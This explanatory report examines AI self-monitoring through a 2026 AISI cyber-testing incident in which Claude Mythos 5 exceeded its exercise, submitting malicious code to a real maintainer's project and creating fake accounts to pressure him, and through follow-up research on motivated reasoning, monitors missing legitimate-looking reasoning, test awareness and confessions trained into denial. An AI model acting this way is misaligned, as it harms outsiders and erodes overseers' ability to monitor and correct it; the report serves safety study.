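A model that recognizes an action as wrong when asked about it may still take that action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, studied one such incident from July 2026. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

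In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary of its work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not involved in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the attack.

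With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25, so the direct instruction was far more effective than the facts that should have led to the same decision.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued attacks that they said would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

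The finding has two possible interpretations. A model might recognize the harm during the task and continue anyway, or it might consider the harm only when asked. Models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model, so the second interpretation probably accounts for many of them. When a model did reason about harm, it often went on to state that its target was simulated. Under either interpretation, a correct answer to a question about harm is poor evidence that the model will act on that answer.

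Some of the models' reasons were also reasoning failures. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its responses as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although human programmers commonly keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because its written reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

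A developer could still use the answers by having a separate program ask a copy of the model about each risky action and block the action unless the copy approves it. The model proposing the action could not then override the copy's answer. But Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer only after the researchers had added several clarifications, so this check might well have failed in the original incident. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless actions such a check would block.

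### How far to rely on it

Self-monitoring is inexpensive because it needs no second model, and it can run on every action. A model reviewing its work in the same conversation also has the whole context and the hidden states from the original attempt, which an outside reader of the text lacks. Barak and colleagues think this could make confessions more accurate, but they have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately to its own actions than to another model's. However, self-attribution bias can make a model more lenient towards its own work in that same conversation.

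Developers can also train self-monitoring without an answer key, as OpenAI did with confessions, so they can apply it to ordinary tasks on a large scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative to the people and programs that monitor it, which may make self-monitoring more valuable. Confessions worked even when GPT-5 Thinking answered without a chain of thought. Probes might provide another source of evidence, though so far they have worked better on some models and kinds of error than on others.

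Self-monitoring can be useful without being very accurate. An agent that withholds its least confident answers can make fewer mistakes even if its confidence is only moderately informative, and a wrong flag does little harm if it only leads to a quick automatic check. Flags that make a model rethink its work need more care, because they do more harm than good when their precision is below the break-even point.

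The strongest objection to relying on self-monitoring is that the same weakness can cause a model to make an error and to miss it. The absence of a flag is therefore much weaker evidence than its presence. In the example with 10,000 actions, the self-monitor doesn't flag 9,465, and 60 of those are faulty, a rate of 0.63% compared with 1% overall. An unflagged action is thus about a third less likely to be faulty than the average action, which would rarely justify removing another safeguard.

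Developers can also damage a good reporting system by how they use the reports. If they retrain a model to stop whatever it confesses to, the training will favour models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and deny it, as the ML Safety Newsletter warns. Hospitals and airlines have the same problem when staff expect to be punished for reporting mistakes. Rewarding the report separately from the work reduces the pressure to hide misbehaviour during confession training, but it doesn't help if the developer later penalizes the behaviours the model reports.

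Better self-awareness could also make models harder to test. Many experiments on error awareness alter something, such as a step in the model's chain of thought or the precision of its weights. A model that could detect these changes might treat them as signs of a test and behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This ability currently seems limited, judging by the tests on edited chains of thought and quantized models.

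Models are much better at recognizing simulated environments than their own reasoning failures. In AISI's 100 simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs, as part of its reasoning, that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the two later models also recognized far more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

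The same doubt applies to a model that flags its errors diligently during an evaluation. Evaluators can reduce it by scoring work the model did for ordinary users, which contains nothing artificial for the model to detect. They would then have to find the errors themselves, including those the model never flagged. At a fault rate of 1%, they would have to check about 6,000 actions to collect the 60 failures that the test battery used.
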